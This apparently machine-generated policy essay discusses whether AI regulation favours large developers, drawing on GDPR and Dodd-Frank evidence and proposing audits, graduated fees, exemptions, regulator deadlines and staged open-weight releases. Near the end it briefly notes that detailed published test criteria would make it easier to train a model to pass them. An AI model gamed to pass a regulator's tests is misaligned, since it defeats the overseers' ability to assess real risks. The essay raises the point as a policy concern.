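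There is good evidence that the law caused the short-run fall. In the first study, three-quarters of the fall happened within two days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of anything else that would have made thousands of websites drop suppliers in the same two days. The long-run effect is much less certain. Websites had been adding suppliers for over a decade, so the recovery could mean that the law's effect wore off, or that ordinary growth hid it. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to separate these explanations, and one is difficult to find because sites outside the law's reach also reacted. The two studies also cover the same law and market, so they are not independent tests of whether regulation entrenches large companies.

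How the market changed may be more relevant to AI than the percentages. Regulators fined none of these suppliers or websites for such practices in 2018, and concentration did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent. The changes came from websites' choice of suppliers. A site could share legal responsibility for what its supplier did, and a famous supplier probably looked safer. An AI law could have a similar effect if it made a hospital responsible for faults in the model it rents. The hospital might drop a small developer whose model was good, even if compliance had cost the developer very little.

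A working paper cited in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* found that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps on Google's app store to disappear. That is a large loss of variety, but the number of apps is weak evidence of how concentrated the market became.

### Small banks after 2010

The effect of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, is much harder to interpret than that of the GDPR. Critics of financial regulation often blame the act for the decline of small banks, but their number would have been expected to fall after 2010 even without it. The number of American banks had already been falling for about 25 years, largely through mergers. Interest rates then stayed close to zero for years, which squeezed the margin between what small banks paid depositors and what they earned on loans. The new rules also took effect gradually,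 so there was no single date around which to look for a sudden change.

Researchers can learn more by comparing banks on either side of a threshold. Dodd-Frank sets several, including one at $10 billion in assets, where a federal consumer agency begins examining a bank. If banks just above the line lend less or merge more often than those just below it, the extra rules are a likely reason. But banks know where the line is, and one that has deliberately stayed at $9.9 billion may differ in other ways from one that has grown past it. The comparison also measures only the effect of crossing the line, not how the rest of the law affected banks that never came near it.

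Bank thresholds that help small companies compete by exempting them may also leave a fast-growing one, such as Silicon Valley Bank, too lightly supervised just when its risks are increasing. The argument about entrenchment tends to overlook this problem.

### When common rules help newcomers

A hospital choosing an AI supplier has heard of Anthropic and OpenAI but has no good way to check whether an unknown start-up tests its models properly, so it may choose a famous name to be safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outside audits could reduce the advantage of being well known. Customers could rely on one shared assessment instead of each making their own, and a careful newcomer could prove that it was careful. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost.

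This is a prediction, and the GDPR is weaker evidence against it than it first seems. Customers moved towards the largest suppliers even though every supplier came under the same law, but in 2018 a small supplier had no widely accepted certificate to show that it complied. An audit would provide one, though its price would matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and the higher levels cost more. If hospitals required the highest level, a start-up might be worse off than it was with no audits.

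Rules can also create business for newcomers. Johnson and colleagues found that use of privacy-related suppliers more than doubled after the GDPR. A law that requires AI testing would give testing companies their first reliable customers.

Large AI companies sometimes oppose regulation. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and its chief global affairs officer said the code went far beyond the law it was supposed to implement, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Zuckerberg later raised concerns about a national American regulator. Anthropic has asked for binding tests, but under a plan that exempts smaller developers. This makes it hard to claim that regulation is simply a scheme by the leading companies. They could still benefit from it, because a company can sincerely dislike a rule that hurts its rivals even more.

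### Ways to reduce the effect

A legislature could replace the sudden jump at $500 million in revenue with a gradual charge. A fee of 4 percent of revenue above that threshold would be $400,000 for a company with $510 million in revenue and $20 million for one with $1 billion. Duties such as safety testing are harder to divide than fees, but the law could add them one at a time as a company grows. This would make the law more complicated and give companies more thresholds to dispute.

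Fees could also be a fixed percentage of revenue from the first dollar. At 0.1 percent, the company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $20 million and the one with $100 million would pay $100,000. The regulator would depend on two or three companies for most of its budget. A partial remedy could come from ARI's plan for private verifiers, in which developers pay into a fund that the regulator controls and no verifier may earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. Thomas has suggested that rules might require developers to spend a minimum share of revenue on safety. The required spending would also grow with the company, but a start-up with a dangerous model and no sales would not have to spend anything.

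Exempting small developers entirely is the simplest way to protect competition, but it gives up the most safety. Because training is cheap, some exempt models will eventually have the abilities that justified supervision. A better compromise would exempt small companies from resident examiners and regular reports but still require a government-funded test for the few most dangerous abilities. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and the tests would still take time.

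A deadline for the regulator would limit the harm from waiting. If officials had not answered within 30 days, the developer could release the model. But testers who ran out of time would have to let through a model they were unsure about, and that risk is hard to justify for an open-weight release, which nobody can reverse. Congress could allow one extension in such cases, if officials gave their reasons in writing.

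Software may reduce the cost of the paperwork. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. This would help small developers most, because they have the fewest compliance staff. It would also leave a period when the models are dangerous but the rule does not yet apply, so the triggers suit reporting duties better than tests for catastrophic abilities. Automation also cannot shorten a compulsory waiting period, as the paper acknowledges.

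To limit favouritism, the regulator could publish its criteria and, after each launch, the dates the developer submitted the model and received an answer. Anyone could then check whether small companies waited longer. But developers would learn something about how their rivals schedule work, and detailed criteria would make it easier to train a model to pass.

Experience with the GDPR suggests also protecting customers from extra liability. If a hospital faced none for choosing any developer with a valid audit, it would have less reason to prefer a famous one, but also less reason to look for faults the auditor had missed.

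A staged release, in which the developer of an open-weight model hosts it before publishing the weights, would preserve some of the benefits of a recall. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. For those 12 days it could still have withdrawn the model if users had found a serious fault. A regulator could require such an interval, perhaps of 30 days, and have testers study the hosted version during it. The developer would still earn some revenue by selling access to that version. Businesses that need to run the model on their own computers would wait longer, and 30 days may be too short to find a rare fault.
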